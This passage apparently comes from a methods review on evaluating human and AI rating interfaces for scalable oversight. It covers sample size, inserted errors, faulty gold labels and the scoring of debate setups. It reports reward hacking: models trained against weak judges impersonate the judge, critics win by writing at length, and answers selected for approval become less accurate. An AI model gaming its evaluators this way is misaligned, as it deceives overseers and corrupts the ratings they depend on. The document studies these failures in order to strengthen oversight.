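A study can be large enough to answer its main question but too small to compare rates of false approval. Recchia and colleagues sized their first study to test whether people with a model's help beat the model alone. Each group made only about 96 judgements of the model's wrong answers. A simple comparison of two groups with that many judgements each can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

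Judgements of the same answer are also related, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar problem in their Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They treated several attempts at the same mathematics question as independent, which made their results look more certain than they were. From 671 judgements of only 20 wrong answers, a team running a rating trial would learn a lot about those 20 but little about other wrong answers. It is better to spread the judgements over many answers and allow for differences between answers in the analysis.

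### Inserted errors, unrealistic shares and practice

A team that has too few natural errors can insert some. It then knows what is wrong with each answer, but the errors may be too easy to spot. When Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, it made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed the instruction with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 was also much less convincing than people when it defended wrong answers.

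Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, prepared their wrong answers to school mathematics problems more carefully. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose plausible misunderstandings, draft at least three wrong solutions, assess them and polish the best one. They asked for conceptual mistakes instead of arithmetic slips, and told the model to remove stylistic clues, such as extra remarks in brackets, that would reveal which solution was wrong.

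Inserted errors can also be too hard to catch, especially if the team keeps only those that an AI reviewer missed, as McAleese and colleagues tried to do with their planted bugs. The simplest check is to mix answers containing natural and inserted errors and compare how often raters approve answers with each kind of error through the current interface. If they approve 50% of the answers with natural errors and 20% of those with inserted ones, the inserted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones.

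The share of wrong answers in the trial also matters. Many experiments make half the answers wrong because, as Recchia and colleagues explain, this gives them equal power to study right and wrong answers. Such a trial also needs fewer ratings, about 700 per interface compared with about 7,100 if only 5% of answers are wrong, before the correction for correlated judgements. But raters who find errors in half the answers have more reason to stay alert than raters who know the model is usually right. A team could run the main trial with extra wrong answers and give a smaller group the share found in normal use, to see whether they approve a larger share of the wrong ones.

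Practice also changes how raters judge, and in the study by Jain and colleagues it removed the benefit of evidence. The trial should therefore include people who already do this work, or last long enough to compare early and late judgements.

### When the gold label is wrong

If a gold label marks a right answer as wrong, a rater who correctly approves that answer appears to have been fooled. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found such labels in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. They at first counted several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers were counted as right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

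*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or its automatic grader and four to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

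Label errors distort this test more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the gold labels are mistaken for 2% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Then 68 answers will be labelled wrong, but 19 of those will actually be right. If a new interface helps raters recognise right answers, they will approve more of those 19, and the interface will appear to let more wrong answers through.

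Ansari and colleagues gave each question to a physicist who knew its subfield. The physicist first checked whether the question was clear and the reference solution correct, then judged the model's answer. A team should do the same for every answer labelled wrong, without telling the expert how the raters voted. It should also check a sample of answers labelled right, because some of them may be wrong.

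Established datasets need the same checks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that machine-made labels were often wrong, and it dropped three datasets because of poor answer quality. One was APPS, the source of the programming problems that Wen and colleagues used. This casts some doubt on their labels for those problems, although it doesn't show how many were wrong.

### Answers chosen to pass

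An interface that works on ordinary answers may fail once a model has learned which wrong answers raters approve. For a harder test, the team can use each interface's ratings to train a model or select its answers, then measure again how often raters approve wrong ones.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came close to running this test in full. They trained two versions of a small model to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. The training data came from an AI judge that compared conversations. It chose the better conversation immediately for one version, and for the other only after receiving more information about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether a television had the resolution the shopper needed. The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to use one of the two versions.

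| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before people learned the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both versions until they learned whether the product met their needs, so a team that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either. The experiment shows that changing what the AI judge sees before rating can greatly change the trained model's effect on people. It doesn't show that the judge that saw the outcome was better at spotting misleading advice from the conversation alone, because that judge had facts the other lacked.

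Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test with an AI judge throughout. They trained a model on mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its answers. When the judge saw only the answer, its approvals rose while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. When the judge also saw objections from a critic trained to argue against the answer, its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer. But without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length.

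In a preliminary run, the judge compared two answers instead of assessing one. The model learned to exploit this format faster, because the judge chose answers for reasons other than correctness. This fits the earlier evidence that surface appeal misleads AI judges more when they compare answers, but nobody has repeated the test with people.

Training a model for every interface is expensive, so a team can select answers instead. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a method called best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The researchers didn't have to repeat the draw. If they ranked a pool of N answers from lowest to highest, the chance of keeping the answer at rank k was:

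(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

If a team draws n = 10 answers with replacement from a pool of 50 and keeps the one rated highest, the pool's top-rated answer has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a single random draw. On a set of coding problems, the AI judge's approval rose as n increased, but accuracy fell. Adding a critic's objections removed this effect. Choosing answers for approval isn't always harmful, since on a set of visual puzzles it raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

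With human raters, a team could train a separate reward model on the ratings from each interface and use it to pick the best of, say, 16 answers to each new question. New raters would then judge the selected answers through the same interface. The team should count how many of the selected answers are wrong and how many of those wrong answers the raters approve. If one interface leaves 30 wrong answers in 100 and raters approve half of them, 15 get through. If another leaves 10 and raters approve 70% of them, only 7 get through, even though its false approval rate is higher.

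Selection puts less pressure on an interface than training does. Arcadia Alignment notes that training might favour tricks that work on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and that its method can't show this. Passing a test based on selection is therefore weaker evidence than failing one.

The comparison is also fair only if each interface is tested with answers optimised against it. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, two arguments that didn't respond to each other helped the AI judge almost as much as a debate did when the questions were easier. But the researchers had trained the model that wrote those arguments to persuade a judge that saw only one side. The two-argument format might have helped less if the model had been trained to persuade a judge that saw both.

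An unusually gullible judge can also distort the result. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the AI judge used by Khan and colleagues had believed a single adviser about 90% of the time. In a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge, accuracy still rose as debaters became stronger.

### Scoring the incentive to be right

Sudhir and colleagues propose a score for how much better a model does by defending a right answer than a wrong one. They call it the agent score difference:

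log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Here p(right) is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the model argues for it, and p(wrong) is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A score of zero means that the model convinces the judge as well by lying as by telling the truth.

They object to average accuracy because it depends on how often today's models choose the correct side. A judge who believes everything would seem very accurate on a sample of their mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side more than 90% of the time. But both probabilities would be 1, so the score would be zero.

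In a small test with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the researchers used a variant of the score based on squared errors. The judge scored 1.24 with no help, while debates scored 1.37–1.42, a single argument scored 1.23, and a single adviser whom the judge could question scored only 0.28–0.37. The researchers told the models which side to argue, so the results depend on how well those models could imitate a determined liar.

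If a team uses approval rates in place of the probabilities, the logarithmic version can give a higher score to raters who reject most of the right answers. Raters who approve 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would score 1.39, while raters who approve 90% and 30% would score 1.10. Subtracting the approval rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers gives 15 percentage points for the first group and 60 for the second. This difference is the reward gap described earlier for automatic checkers.

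Sudhir and colleagues also suggest looking at the worst score as well as the average, since one serious failure could matter more than many small successes. In a rating project, this would mean finding the topics or kinds of error where wrong answers get the highest ratings. Some topics will look bad by chance when each has only a few ratings, so the team should test the worst ones again with new raters and new answers.
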